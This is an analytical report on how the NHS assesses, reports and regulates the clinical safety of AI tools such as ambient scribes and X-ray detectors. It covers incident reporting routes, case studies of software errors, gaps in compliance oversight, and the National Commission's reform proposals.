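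The time studies don't show whether scribes make care safer. A lighter workload could plausibly help, since a doctor who looks at the patient instead of the screen may notice more, but testing this requires evidence about patients. Health Innovation West Midlands, which helps the NHS to adopt scribes, acknowledged in *Ambient Voice Technology (AVT)* in November 2026 that scribes' effects on cost and safety were "still not well understood". A trust that wants to weigh the benefit against the risk should measure both in the same pilot, by timing the clinicians and checking a sample of their signed notes against the recordings.

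### HSSIB's investigation

HSSIB opened an investigation into scribes in August 2026, after national bodies and others told it about possible safety problems in hospitals. *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals* says that adoption is accelerating before anyone fully understands the safety implications, and that national work has concentrated on efficiency. HSSIB also doubts that the routes for reporting AI incidents are mature enough to pick up new risks.

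The investigators will ask how scribes have contributed, or could contribute, to patient harm, what the safety risks are, and how people understand accountability for them locally and nationally. The last question may be the hardest, because the MHRA does not regulate ordinary scribes as devices and NHS England leaves assurance to local organisations, which rely on clinicians to check every note.

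HSSIB will use a framework it developed for AI systems in general and expects to publish its report in summer 2027. Its investigation page lists no interim findings. The investigation focuses on acute hospital care for adults, so it will not directly examine general practice, including the 1,239 practices covered by the Midlands purchase.

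## How AI incidents are reported and what they show

When an AI tool makes a mistake in a hospital, staff can record it in the hospital's incident system, which shares the record with LFPSE (Learn From Patient Safety Events), the national NHS database. If the tool is a medical device, they can also report it to the MHRA through its Yellow Card scheme. Neither report is certain to reach the manufacturer, so the hospital has to contact the company as well.

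| Route | What it covers | Who sees the report |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital's incident system | Anything that harmed a patient or could have | The hospital's patient safety team, and the CSO if someone passes it on |
| LFPSE | The same events, from any NHS organisation | NHS England, the hospital and its integrated care board, with some sharing with the MHRA and others |
| Yellow Card | Medicines and medical devices | The MHRA |
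| Notice to the manufacturer | Whatever the customer chooses to send | The manufacturer |

According to NHS England's *Record a patient safety event*, GP practices and other small organisations without an incident system can record events directly in LFPSE, and patients have their own online form. NHS England reviews the records for new risks but doesn't investigate individual incidents.

AI errors clearly belong in LFPSE. The current definition, which HSSIB quotes, covers "any issue involving digital technology", including automation and AI, if it affects or could affect clinical decisions or care. An event can qualify even if nobody was hurt. NHS England's *Policy guidance on recording patient safety events and levels of harm* counts it as a near miss when a patient receives an invitation for the wrong procedure and queries it before attending.

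### What staff record about the software

The LFPSE question flow from NHS England (2026) begins with questions about what happened and what was involved, such as medicines, devices, or "IT systems or software". A recorder who selects software can then enter the type of system, its manufacturer, its version number and how it was involved. They can also enter the supplier's reference number if someone has already reported the problem to the company. For an AI product, the version number may be the most useful detail, because a new version can make different mistakes.

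None of the questions mentions AI. The flow doesn't list the possible answers, so AI may be an option for the type of system, but a recorder could just as easily describe the X-ray tool as imaging software.

The more serious problem arises when the recorder doesn't realise that software was involved. If they select "none of the above", they are then asked whether people's activities differed from what was expected. If a radiologist missed a cancer that the AI also failed to flag, the national record could then describe the radiologist's mistake without naming the product.

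Selecting "devices" instead of software has a smaller disadvantage, which is that the recorder can enter a manufacturer, model and serial number but is not asked separately for the software version. Recorders can select more than one category, and should select both for an AI medical device.

Staff grade incidents by the harm that occurred, not the harm that could have. If a doctor notices that an AI scribe has invented an allergy and deletes it, the grade is "no harm". The grade matters because, according to NHS England's *Progress against digital clinical safety strategic commitments* (2023), digital safety experts formally review every incident that indicates severe harm or death. Near misses are not guaranteed this review, although they may reveal the same fault before anyone gets hurt.

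The number of records is a poor guide to the number of patients affected. If an incident affects more than 10 people, the recorder need only enter the details of the person most seriously harmed and describe the rest in the free text. A faulty update that affected 300 patients could therefore appear as one incident.

### What the Yellow Card scheme misses

The MHRA told HSSIB that it had received no Yellow Card reports about electronic prescribing software, although it had contacted every manufacturer of these products after a 2022 recommendation and had taken steps to improve reporting. But HSSIB found 127 incidents in LFPSE that staff had attributed to this software. The difference is partly because many prescribing systems aren't medical devices, and the Yellow Card scheme accepts reports about software only if it is one. Most ambient scribes have been outside the scheme for the same reason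 since the MHRA changed its policy in July 2026.

Even when the product is a medical device, staff may not connect it with the harm. MHRA's *Identifying adverse incidents for Software as a Medical Device* describes indirect harm as the most probable outcome of a software incident. The software influences a decision, and a clinician's action or inaction then harms the patient. Staff see a late diagnosis or a missed dose, which someone has to trace back to the software.

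One of HSSIB's hospital cases, which did not involve AI, shows how hard this can be. Staff paused an older man's blood thinner because of a nosebleed. They intended to restart it after a procedure but did not, and he had a stroke two days later and died. HSSIB found that the prescribing software had no prompt to remind staff to review the paused medicine. A colleague reporting the incident might reasonably have written that a doctor forgot to restart a drug, without mentioning the missing prompt.

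### How a report should reopen the hazard log

Suppose doctors at the hospital with the X-ray tool diagnose lung cancer in a patient whose X-ray had a normal report seven months earlier. A radiologist looks at the old image, sees the tumour and records an incident. The CSO has to find out what happened, because each explanation affects a different part of the hazard log:

| What the CSO finds | What to reassess | Who can reduce the risk |
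|---|---|---|
| The link was down and the tool never analysed the X-ray | The "not processed" label | Hospital |
| The tool and the reader both missed the tumour | The tool's detection rate and the readers' catch rate | Manufacturer and hospital |
| The tool flagged the tumour and the reader dismissed the flag | Training and the number of false alarms | Hospital, and the manufacturer if it can reduce false alarms |
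| The previous version flags the tumour but the current one doesn't | The tests before each update | Manufacturer |

The hazard log predicts some missed cancers, so one miss does not disprove the supplier's figures. The CSO should add the miss to a running total and compare that total with the expected number. The hospital should also send the manufacturer the anonymised image, the software version and the detection threshold. Oskrochi and colleagues explain that DCB0129 requires manufacturers to keep reducing risks in light of the incidents customers report. If the fault could affect other hospitals, the manufacturer should revise its safety case and send it to all of them so that their CSOs can update their hazard logs.

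This process can fail before the report leaves the trust. HSSIB found that digital safety and patient safety teams may work in isolation from each other, both locally and nationally. If the patient safety team closes an incident without telling the CSO, the hazard log is not updated. A trust could largely prevent this by sending the CSO a copy of every incident report that involves software.

Relying on the number of reports can also be misleading. The supplier in the example expects about 10 cancers a year to be missed by both the tool and the reader, but the true number could be 42. If staff recognise and report one in ten of those, the supplier will receive about four reports and may conclude that its product is performing better than expected. Incident reports are a good way to discover new kinds of failure, but to find out how often a known failure happens, the hospital still has to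 match cancer diagnoses to earlier X-rays.

Reports are much more useful when combined. Suppose 20 hospitals each report four missed cancers a year, and a quarter of the 80 cases involve the same model of portable X-ray machine. Each hospital would see about one such case and probably think nothing of it, but the manufacturer would see 20. The hospitals can't easily find this pattern themselves. According to NHS England's *Learn from Patient Safety Events (LFPSE) Service*, providers can see their own records, care boards can see those of their local providers, and anyone who wants more has to ask NHS England.

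Updates make the pattern harder to interpret. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop*, which describes a February 2026 discussion between regulators, companies, clinicians and researchers, notes that the effects of changing an AI device may emerge only in use. It therefore calls for monitoring before and after each change to provide a baseline. Participants also worried that several updates could together change a product's risks, even if each was minor. The report is not MHRA policy, but the advice is sound. A hospital that knows which version was running during each incident can at least check whether reports increased after an update.

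### How many AI incidents staff have reported

NHS England's *Patient Safety Event Data Quarterly Publication* (2026) has no separate figure for AI, so the number of incidents that involved it is unknown. The publication covers January to March 2026, when staff and others recorded 804,069 patient safety incidents. For most of them, the recorder selected "none of the above" when asked what was involved. Among the rest, the most common answers were medicines, devices, and IT systems or software, so staff regularly report problems with software.

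All 205 NHS trusts recorded incidents, but only 573 of the 6,235 GP practices did. Those practices recorded 1,554 incidents, or about one for every four practices in England. This matters for AI because GP practices use AI scribes heavily, and a scribe's mistake is far more likely to reach the national database if it happens in a hospital clinic than in a GP surgery.

NHS England warns that a low recording rate may mean that staff aren't recording incidents, not that care is safe. Rates at acute trusts ranged from 9 to 124 incidents per 1,000 bed days. Differences in patients and care probably explain some of that range, but the gap is nearly fourteenfold, so differences in what staff choose to record must explain much of it.

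HSSIB's experience with prescribing software suggests that it would be difficult to count AI incidents by searching the text of the records. HSSIB searched the relevant categories and the term "ePMA" (electronic prescribing and medicines administration), which produced 1,837 records. Investigators then read through them to find the 127 that staff had attributed to the software. These contained little detail, with many questions left blank and some descriptions unclear about what had happened. AI incidents would be harder to search for, because doctors might refer to an AI scribe by its brand name, call it "the dictation", or attribute its error to their own typing.

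NHS England had added three digital safety fields to LFPSE by October 2023, but in 2026 it told HSSIB it was still working to capture digital safety incidents better. Any new category for AI would take time to produce useful figures, because in early 2026 acute trusts were still submitting only 14% of their incidents on the latest version of the form's questions and answers.

### What people relied on in four cases

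There are no national figures, so the best evidence comes from individual cases. Two of the cases below involve AI and two involve ordinary software. Only the penicillin case comes from hospitals.

| Case | Setting | What people relied on | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anima's record summary | GP practice | A member of staff checking each summary | The uncorrected version went into the record |
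| Babylon's symptom checker | App used by patients at home | The company's own testing | A doctor outside the company kept finding unsafe advice |
| QRISK2 calculator (not AI) | GP practices | A score that GPs could not easily check | Some patients had wrong scores over seven years |
| Penicillin allergy records (not AI) | Hospital prescribing software | Staff choosing the right drug from a list | Some patients received penicillin despite their allergy |

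### The false diabetes diagnosis

In 2025, a healthy man in his mid-20s in London was invited to diabetic eye screening, although he did not have diabetes. A nurse questioned the diagnosis at a routine blood test the next day, and they looked through his records together. They found a summary labelled as generated by Annie, an AI tool from Anima Health that helps GP practices process incoming documents. Nolan (2025) describes the case in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, published by *Fortune*, which reviewed the records.

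The man had recently been to hospital with severe tonsillitis, which the summary did not mention. Instead, it recorded chest pain, breathlessness and probable angina due to heart disease. It also included a diagnosis of type 2 diabetes and a list of medicines with doses. The document had supposedly come from "Health Hospital" at "456 Care Road" in "Health City".

Matthew Noble, a doctor who spoke for the NHS, said that Annie only suggested codes and a summary, and that a person had to review every document before filing it. He called the incident a "one-off case of human error". A staff member at the practice had noticed the mistake and started to correct it, but was distracted and saved the original version. Another NHS employee told Nolan that such errors were "fairly inevitable" if an AI system produced completely inaccurate summaries. Anima did not respond to Nolan's questions about the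 incident.

Both explanations can be true, but they lead to different changes in the hazard log. If the cause is a distracted employee, the practice might offer more training or a quieter room. If the product also contributed by allowing a rejected draft to be filed, Anima could delete the draft as soon as someone starts to correct it, or require a second confirmation before adding a new long-term diagnosis. Changing the product is better because the safeguard still works when the employee is tired. The main concern in most studies of automation bias is that people won't spot errors. The reviewer in this case did spot the error, yet the false diagnosis still reached the record.

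The strange address, "456 Care Road", deserves its own investigation because it reads like sample text, which suggests that the summary may have had nothing to do with the man's hospital letter. This is only a guess, but a sample document that ended up in a live record would need a different fix from a model that misread a letter about tonsillitis. The practice could easily test whether the case was a one-off by searching all its records for the address, and Anima could ask its other customers to do the same. Nolan's article doesn't mention any such search.

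The incident meets the definition for LFPSE and closely resembles NHS England's example of a near miss. Annie was also registered as a Class I medical device, so someone could have submitted a Yellow Card report. Nolan doesn't mention whether anyone made either report. If the practice had recorded the incident in LFPSE purely as human error, the recorder could have skipped the questions about the product.

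We don't know what the safety cases for Annie contain, so we can't tell whether Anima or the practice had foreseen this failure or how they had scored it. About five weeks before the article was published, Anima said in *Full Compliance with NHS England AVT Requirements* (2025) that it met every NHS England requirement for ambient voice technology. That statement was about its scribe, a different product, and is not evidence about Annie.

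### Babylon's symptom checker

Babylon, a London company, offered an app where patients typed in their symptoms and received advice on what might be wrong and where to seek help. From 2017, David Watkins, an NHS cancer consultant, tested it with invented patients and posted the results online, at first under a pseudonym. In one well-known test, the app suggested a panic attack or depression to a woman with sudden chest pain, but warned a man with the same symptoms of a possible heart attack.

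Babylon had registered the checker as a Class I medical device, the class that needs no outside certification. The content of any DCB0129 safety case for the app is unknown.

In February 2020, Babylon publicly called Watkins a troll. It said he had run about 2,400 tests and raised concerns about fewer than 100, and that its own clinicians had found genuine errors in only 20. In December 2020, the MHRA told Watkins in a letter that his concerns were valid and that it shared them.

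Twenty errors in 2,400 tests is less than 1%, but this is not the error rate for real patients, because Watkins was looking for failures and may have chosen difficult cases. He may also have missed some errors. The rate matters less than the company's argument implied. If one of the 20 was a heart attack that the app treated as anxiety, the manufacturer had a specific hazard to analyse, however many other tests the app had passed. There was also no clinician to catch the error before the patient read the advice. A patient who stayed at home because of that advice might never have known it was wrong, so the company could not expect users to report this kind of failure.

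### Seven years of wrong QRISK2 scores

QRISK2, a fixed formula rather than a modern AI product, estimated a patient's chance of having a heart attack or stroke within 10 years. GPs used it to help decide whom to offer statins. One GP software system mapped patients' coded records to the calculator incorrectly, which gave some patients the wrong score. Oskrochi and colleagues report that clinicians had to review seven years' worth of these patients after the error was discovered.

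As an invented example, suppose a patient's true risk was 12% but the screen showed 8%. With a 10% threshold for offering a statin, the GP would reasonably not have offered one. If the patient had a heart attack four years later, nobody would have had reason to suspect the calculator, because some people with a true risk of 8% have heart attacks too. No single patient's outcome could reveal the fault, so someone would have had to recalculate a set of scores independently and compare them with those on the screen.

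The same applies to an AI tool that predicts risk, but correcting the results may be harder. Once programmers had corrected the QRISK2 error, they could recalculate every affected patient's score exactly. A hospital that found a fault in an AI model could do this only if it had kept the original inputs and knew which version had produced each result. Before deleting these records to save space or protect privacy, hospitals should decide how they would identify the patients affected by a fault.

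### Why hospitals may not hear about each other's incidents

The penicillin case shows how long a known problem can take to become a national warning. Staff had recorded some patients' penicillin allergies in hospital prescribing systems as allergies to penicillamine, which is not an antibiotic. The two names could appear next to each other in alphabetical lists. Some of these patients then received penicillin-based antibiotics and had life-threatening reactions, and at least one reportedly died.

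According to HSSIB, a hospital pharmacist reported the problem in 2019, but the national alert did not come until 2025. The alert told organisations to find the affected patients, correct their records and work with suppliers to prevent further errors. Any of the hospitals could have taken these steps years earlier if it had known about the problem.

HSSIB found that manufacturers, trusts and national bodies relied on informal routes, such as user groups and professional networks, to share problems with prescribing software. A trust may hear about a fault within days if one of its pharmacists is active in the right group, while another trust with the same product may never hear about it. NHS England lists better feedback on digital safety among its priorities. For AI, the quickest improvement would probably be to require suppliers, by contract, to tell every customer about any serious incident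 at another site, since they already know who uses each version.

### Why few hospital AI cases would not show that the tools are safe

Coroners can find faults that staff did not report. When an inquest in England or Wales reveals a risk of further deaths, the coroner must write to whoever could reduce it, and the report and reply are usually published. After a death at the University Hospital of North Durham in 2022, for example, the coroner raised concerns about a new electronic record system that did not clearly show which emergency patients were most seriously ill. That system was not an AI product, but a coroner could examine an AI tool's part in a death in the same way.

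Coroners can identify AI incidents only when someone has died, so this route misses patients who survive a late diagnosis. The coroner also has to learn that software was involved. An inquest into a death from lung cancer might examine the GP's referral and the wait for a scan without anyone mentioning that an AI tool had put the first X-ray at the back of the queue.

Much of the evidence on scribe errors so far comes from patients who read their own notes and complained to Healthwatch. Hospital patients have less chance to spot an imaging tool's errors, because they rarely see its output and could not judge it if they did. The staff who could judge it often learn the diagnosis months later, if at all. A fault in a hospital AI tool may therefore go unreported, even if it harms more people than an obvious mistake in a letter. HSSIB's investigation of scribes in hospitals may find unreported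 cases, but it will not cover imaging tools.

Hospitals could compare AI results with later diagnoses without waiting for better national reporting. Cancer teams already meet to discuss new diagnoses, and for each patient with an earlier X-ray, someone could check whether an AI tool had analysed it and what the tool found. The example hospital diagnoses about 10 lung cancers a week, so this would take perhaps an hour of staff time. Staff would record each mismatch in the incident system with the product and version, even if nobody had suspected the software.

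## Who checks compliance, and what stronger checks are proposed

A hospital can put an AI product into use even if only its own staff and the supplier have read the safety case. In May 2026, HSSIB found that no national body oversees or enforces manufacturers' or care providers' compliance with the digital safety standards. HSSIB was investigating electronic prescribing software in acute hospitals, but the gap almost certainly affects AI products too, because they come under the same standards and national bodies. General practice is partly different, because NHS England certifies suppliers of primary care systems against its own clinical safety rules.

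### Who can check, and what they rely on

Several organisations could in principle notice that a hospital's safety case is missing or poor:

| Who | What they can check | What they rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital board and executives | Whether the product is safe enough to buy and use | The supplier's documents and their own CSO |
| Procurement framework | Whether the supplier says it meets the required standards | The supplier's self-assessment |
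| Care Quality Commission (CQC) | Whether care is safe, and sometimes whether a safety case exists | Evidence from the trust |
| NHS England | Very little, since nobody reports compliance to it | Trusts and suppliers following the rules |
| MHRA | Medical devices | The manufacturer's decision on whether its product is one |
| Courts | What went wrong for one patient | Evidence from both sides, after the harm |

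A procurement framework is a list of suppliers from which NHS organisations can buy. NHS England recommends one for prescribing software, and trusts must use a framework if NHS England has agreed the funding. The 21 suppliers on the recommended framework have each declared that they meet DCB0129, and they review their answers once a year. The organisation that runs the framework does not check these answers, but HSSIB found that people still assumed a listed product was good or safe. Buyers could easily make the same mistake with the national registry of ambient scribes, which also depends on self-certification.

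The CQC, which inspects care providers, told HSSIB that it does not enforce the standards. It might confirm that a safety case exists, but would be unlikely to assess one because of the technical skill required. Staff at trusts and national bodies, including NHS England, thought the CQC was responsible for checking compliance with the standards. NHS England staff had asked the CQC to confirm this, but the position remained unclear. Chief pharmacists said that only some inspectors asked about DCB0160.

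Inspectors focus on outcomes, such as whether a patient received the wrong medicine. If nobody reports that software contributed to an error, inspectors may never examine the software. This is a particular weakness for AI, because a missed cancer may be recorded only as a radiologist's mistake.

The MHRA has stronger powers, but a manufacturer first decides for itself whether its product is a medical device. The MHRA gives advice if asked and can act if it learns of a breach, but no regulator routinely checks a manufacturer's decision that its product isn't a device. HSSIB also found a gap between connected products. A prescribing system may display the result of an allergy check done by another system, which is a device, without having gone through device testing itself. Some manufacturers voluntarily apply device-level checks to their prescribing software, and HSSIB encourages others to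 do the same. A hospital buying an ordinary ambient scribe could ask its supplier for the same checks.

NHS England gets no routine information on whether trusts comply with the standards, and it takes no action if they don't. Staff at one trust contrasted this with information governance, where failing to meet a mandatory standard has consequences.

That leaves the hospital to check compliance. Trusts usually had a temporary project team buy prescribing software and disbanded it after implementation, and most of its members were unlikely to do the job twice. One interviewee said that "the only thing that mattered was the price". Manufacturers described some trusts' questions about the standards as a "checklist type approach" that could give false reassurance.

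A product can pass these checks without anyone examining the evidence behind the supplier's safety claims. Suppose the supplier of the X-ray tool declares that it meets DCB0129, and a framework lists the tool on that basis. The hospital treats the listing as evidence of safety, and a CQC inspector later confirms that a safety case is on file. None of these four organisations has asked where the supplier got its claim that readers catch 80% of the missed cancers.

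### Liability when a patient sues

A court could examine that claim closely, but only after a patient has come to harm and sued. The patient would generally have to show that the care fell below a reasonable standard and that this caused the injury. For a missed cancer, the patient would have to discover that an AI tool had analysed the X-ray and show that an earlier diagnosis would have made a difference. Court cases can compensate patients, but they are a slow and unreliable way to find unsafe products.

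On 10 September 2026, NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against NHS organisations in England, published guidance and answers to common questions about liability and indemnity when NHS organisations use AI. They are meant to help those organisations understand how NHS Resolution's schemes operate when AI is used.

Liability means legal responsibility for harm, while indemnity covers who pays for it. Even if a scheme pays a patient on the trust's behalf, the trust and the supplier may still disagree about who was at fault. Their contract will then matter a great deal, especially if it says who had to warn whom about a change to the model. A trust should check both its NHS cover and the supplier's contract before go-live. Neither can make up for a weak safety case, because they deal with the cost of harm after it has happened.

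### What HSSIB recommended

HSSIB made three recommendations about checking compliance. First, it asked NHS England and the Department of Health and Social Care to develop expert-led external assurance for the information standards that apply to prescribing software. Second, it asked them to give trusts more support, including access to digital safety expertise and better checks on suppliers that want to join a procurement framework. Third, it asked the CQC to include continuing compliance with DCB0160 in its new assessment frameworks.

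The first and third proposals would directly address the lack of oversight, but all three cover only prescribing software. Building an expert review service for that software alone would make little sense, because reviewing a hospital's AI products takes the same skills.

There is also reason to doubt that this will happen quickly. HSSIB's predecessor made a similar recommendation to the CQC in 2022, and four years later HSSIB was still asking the CQC to include the standard. The CQC had been planning a single assessment framework for all providers, but it later abandoned this and published draft frameworks for each sector, with comments open until 12 June 2026.

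Even if the CQC agrees, its inspectors will mostly be able to check only whether a document exists. That would still be useful, because 70% of the products in the freedom of information survey had no safety case report on file under either standard, but it would do much less to identify poor reports.

Testing may be a better way to find unsafe systems. The ePRaSE programme lets hospitals test whether their prescribing software, as they have configured it, detects dangerous prescriptions. Its results showed that trusts using the same manufacturer's product differed markedly in how well they prevented errors, and that local configuration and maintenance mattered more than the manufacturer's design. Reviewing the manufacturer's DCB0129 documents could not have revealed those differences. HSSIB's predecessor suggested in 2019 that the NHS consider making the test compulsory every year, and several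 people who commented on the 2026 report wanted trusts to use tests of this kind.

The NHS could do something similar for ambient scribes. A national team could record one set of test consultations for every trust to run after major updates, instead of each trust inventing its own. The team would need to keep some recordings secret and replace them regularly, or suppliers could tune their products to the test.

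### The review of the standards

NHS England began its review with 11 focus groups in 2025. According to NHS England, all of them wanted the standards to remain mandatory and concluded that no existing alternative could replace them. Manufacturers agreed, and a company that already pays for a clinical safety officer and a safety case has good reason to want its competitors to do the same.

The groups also widely supported stricter requirements for riskier products, similar to the classes in medical device law. The gaps they identified included AI, interactions between complex systems, work across organisations and monitoring after go-live. They consistently thought the current ways of ensuring compliance were too weak, and called for better tracking, clearer consequences and closer links with inspection.

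The public consultation, which closed in September 2026, covered many of these points. NHS England divided its questions into one part on the requirements themselves and another on guidance and wider support:

| Change under consideration | Part of the consultation |
|---|---|
| Decide whether the standards apply to medical devices | Requirements |
| Set different requirements for products with different risks | Requirements |
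| Add cybersecurity requirements | Requirements |
| Cover connections with other companies' systems | Guidance and support |
| Accept long, safe use as partial evidence for old systems | Guidance and support |
| Extend the guidance to AI | Guidance and support |
| Certify products or suppliers | Guidance and support |
| Improve compliance and oversight | Guidance and support |

The answer to the first question could settle whether a hospital needs a safety case for a standalone fracture detector. Official sources disagree on this. If NHS England decides that the standards don't apply to devices, hospitals will need another formal way to assess local risks.

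NHS England told respondents that changes to the standards would probably come from answers to the part on requirements. The questions on AI and oversight were in the other part, where answers were optional. NHS England therefore seems more likely to issue guidance on AI than to require more evidence, such as results for each patient group. This is not certain, because respondents could still propose new requirements in an open question.

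The questions on compliance are also milder than what the focus groups asked for. NHS England listed templates, training, mentoring and certification as possible support, then asked an open question about how to strengthen oversight "over time". It did not offer inspection or penalties as options.

Clive Flashman, chief digital officer at the charity Patient Safety Learning, wants to keep the standards but change how organisations use them. In *My submission to the national review of clinical risk management standards*, Flashman (2026) argued that the standards have become a documentation exercise to satisfy procurement. He wants patients to be involved in the process, digital incidents to feed into national learning through the Learn from Patient Safety Events service (LFPSE), and clinical safety officers (CSOs) to have more time, authority and protection. Oskrochi and colleagues have also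 argued for the last of these changes. The consultancy 8fold Governance, by contrast, mainly wants hospitals to ask suppliers for less paperwork.

These positions are fairly close, since a hospital could ask for fewer documents from the supplier of a simple booking system and spend the time it saved on the X-ray tool. The main disagreement is over who decides which products are simple.

NHS England has promised a report on the consultation responses, including its proposed approach to revising the standards. It expects to update some guidance and templates quickly, while other changes will take longer. However, HSSIB says that current information standards notices will stop being valid after July 2027 because of changes in the law. This appears to include the notices for DCB0129 and DCB0160, which would give NHS England only about ten months from the close of the consultation to revise or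 reissue them.

### What the National Commission recommended

While NHS England was reviewing its standards, the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, launched by the MHRA in September 2025, was considering how to regulate medical AI. Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare*, a law firm's summary of the Commission's call for evidence, says that 761 individuals and organisations responded, and that the main finding was a need for significant reform but "not a complete overhaul". Of the respondents, 73% disagreed that the current framework was sufficient to ensure safety and performance, and 65% wanted more monitoring after release. Those who respond to a call for evidence may be more critical than others, so the percentages do not measure opinion across the NHS.

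The Commission published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026. According to MHRA's *What the National Commission’s recommendations mean for you* (2026), the Commission's central conclusion is that regulation needs to be more proportionate, cover a product's whole life and involve the whole health system.

For hospitals, the most important proposals concern shared responsibility. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, the Commission wants contracts between suppliers and care providers to set out which risk controls each side will provide. This could prevent a common problem with safety cases, in which a supplier lists "clinician checks the output" as a control but the hospital never agrees to give clinicians time for the checks. The Commission also wants the health department to work with other organisations so that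 patients can get redress when care involving AI falls below a reasonable standard.

The Commission recommended an "AI readiness toolbox" to help providers judge whether they can use a particular product safely. Providers would share their methods and controls, and in return could see what others had done. Earlier, HSJ's *Trusts could face ‘AI readiness’ test* had reported that the Commission was considering a test that trusts would have to pass before using AI. With the toolbox, trusts would assess themselves instead. This would be easier for a trust with one part-time CSO, but the trusts that most overestimate their readiness are also the least likely to notice that they are doing so.

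Other recommendations would expand the MHRA's role. Manufacturers would report more regularly on how their AI devices perform, including when performance declines, and could face fines if they broke the law. The MHRA would also approve some planned changes in advance, so that a company could update its model without restarting the approval process each time. HSSIB's *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026) particularly welcomed a proposal for the MHRA to issue guidance on human factors, meaning how people use a product in practice. Such guidance could encourage the X-ray tool's supplier to measure, before selling it to a hospital, how often readers catch its mistakes.

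The Commission was also concerned about Class I devices, because many AI manufacturers declare their own products Class I and nobody fully understands the risks. Babylon's symptom checker and Anima's document tool were both Class I.

Most of these proposals work through medical device law, which no longer covers ordinary ambient scribes. Unless the government changed the definition of a device, a supplier could not be fined under that law for a scribe that left out medicines, even many of them. Stronger oversight of these products still has to come through the two NHS standards.

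Suppliers were broadly supportive. In Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare*, Satya Raghuvanshi of Accurx said the company reviews a random sample of its scribe's notes every month and uses any problems it finds to improve the product. This is good practice and goes well beyond a one-off test, but the company is checking its own product. A hospital should therefore ask to see the results and ask how the reviewers look for omissions.

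### What the government has committed to

On 6 October 2026 the government accepted all 44 recommendations, according to MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). Acceptance covers commitments of very different strength:

| Commitment | Timing |
|---|---|
| Test ways to monitor AI devices after release, in the third phase of the AI Airlock | Applications opened in October 2026 |
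| Publish draft guidance on managing changes to AI devices | By December 2026 |
| Consult on which AI products are devices and how to classify them | 2027 |
| Explore staged authorisation | No date given in the published summaries |

The first three come from the MHRA. The Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026) confirms that the Airlock's new phase will focus on monitoring and safe management throughout a device's life. Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026) describes the other commitments, including the plan to "explore" staged authorisation.

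The guidance on changes should help hospitals soonest, because a model update can suddenly undermine a safety case. Reclassification will take much longer because the government has to consult, decide and then probably change regulations. Meanwhile, hospitals will continue to buy products under the present rules.

### What each proposal would fix and cost

The proposals address different failures, and some would save trusts work while others would add to it:

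| Proposal | Failure it addresses | Effect on small suppliers | Effect on stretched trusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public register of safety documents | Buyers can't always see documents before signing | Little extra work, but less secrecy | Saves time on requests |
| Shared assessments | Every trust repeats the same review | Fewer questionnaires | Saves time, but local tests remain |
| Risk tiers | Simple products use up CSO time | Cheaper for simple products, dearer for risky ones | Saves time if the tiers are right |
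| Inspection | Nobody notices missing safety cases | More requests from customers | A large initial backlog |
| Staged authorisation | Early tests don't predict performance in use | Earlier sales, but costly follow-up | Extra work for the first trusts |

The Commission's blueprint includes public access to safety information, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *RCR welcomes expert commission's blueprint for healthcare AI regulation*. A searchable register would be one way to provide it. Suppliers already have to write DCB0129 documents, so publishing them would take little extra work. Competitors could then copy suppliers' hazard logs, which some would object to, but copying a good list of hazards is mostly good for safety. A supplier could keep confidential technical details in a separate file for buyers.

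Shared assessments would probably save the most time. If 100 trusts buy the X-ray tool and each spends three days examining the supplier's safety case, the total is 300 days. If one expert team spent 20 days on it and each trust needed half a day to read the team's findings, the total would be 70 days. The trusts could use the 230 days saved for local tests. A mistake by the shared team would reach all 100 trusts, so the team should publish its reasoning and any doubts rather than just a pass.

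A fixed fee of £30,000 for expert reviews would take 3% of annual sales from a company that sells £1 million of software, but 0.03% from one that sells £100 million. Public funding or fees based on sales would be fairer to small companies. Manufacturers and others also warned HSSIB that overly strict standards for prescribing software could lead some companies to withdraw from England.

Tiers would reduce this burden, and Health Innovation Network, which helps the NHS adopt new products, supports them. Its *Aligning vision and reality* suggests following the evidence standards of NICE, the body that assesses treatments for the NHS, which match the evidence required to the type of product. But a supplier that chooses its own tier has a reason to choose a low one. An AI scribe might look like simple office software, but it could leave a blood thinner out of a letter. The tier should therefore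 depend on what happens if the output is wrong and whether anyone is likely to notice, and someone other than the supplier should confirm the tier.

Inspection is the most direct remedy for missing documents. If reviewers read 10 safety cases a year at each of about 200 trusts and spent a day on each, they would need 2,000 days, or only about nine full-time staff nationally. Trusts would have to do most of the work. A trust with 49 products and safety cases for a quarter of them would have 37 left to write. At five days each, this would take 185 days, about two-thirds of the annual working time of the average trust's 1.3 full-time CSOs. If the CQC started enforcing the standard before trusts had help with the backlog, many would probably copy the supplier's hazard log to pass the inspection. Shared assessments and tiers should come first, and inspectors should begin with the riskiest products.

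Staged authorisation would let a supplier first deploy its product, under extra controls, with a few providers that had shown they were ready for AI, while it collected evidence for full approval. Paperwork alone cannot provide this evidence, because nobody knows how readers will behave with an AI tool until they use it.

Five hospitals the size of the one in the X-ray example would see 2,600 cancers a year. If the tool missed 10% of them, the 260 misses would be enough to estimate the share that readers caught to within about six percentage points. One hospital would have only about 13 misses in its first three months. If its readers caught eight, the 95% confidence interval for that share would run from about 36% to 82%. However, the diagnoses would take months to arrive, and a small supplier might run out of money while it waited.

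The first hospitals would also have to link X-rays to later diagnoses, which many trusts can't do. Those that can are likely to have more staff and better data, and their radiologists may have more time to check each X-ray. Their catch rate could therefore be higher than at a trust that relies on weekend locums, so full approval should require results from at least one ordinary, overstretched hospital.
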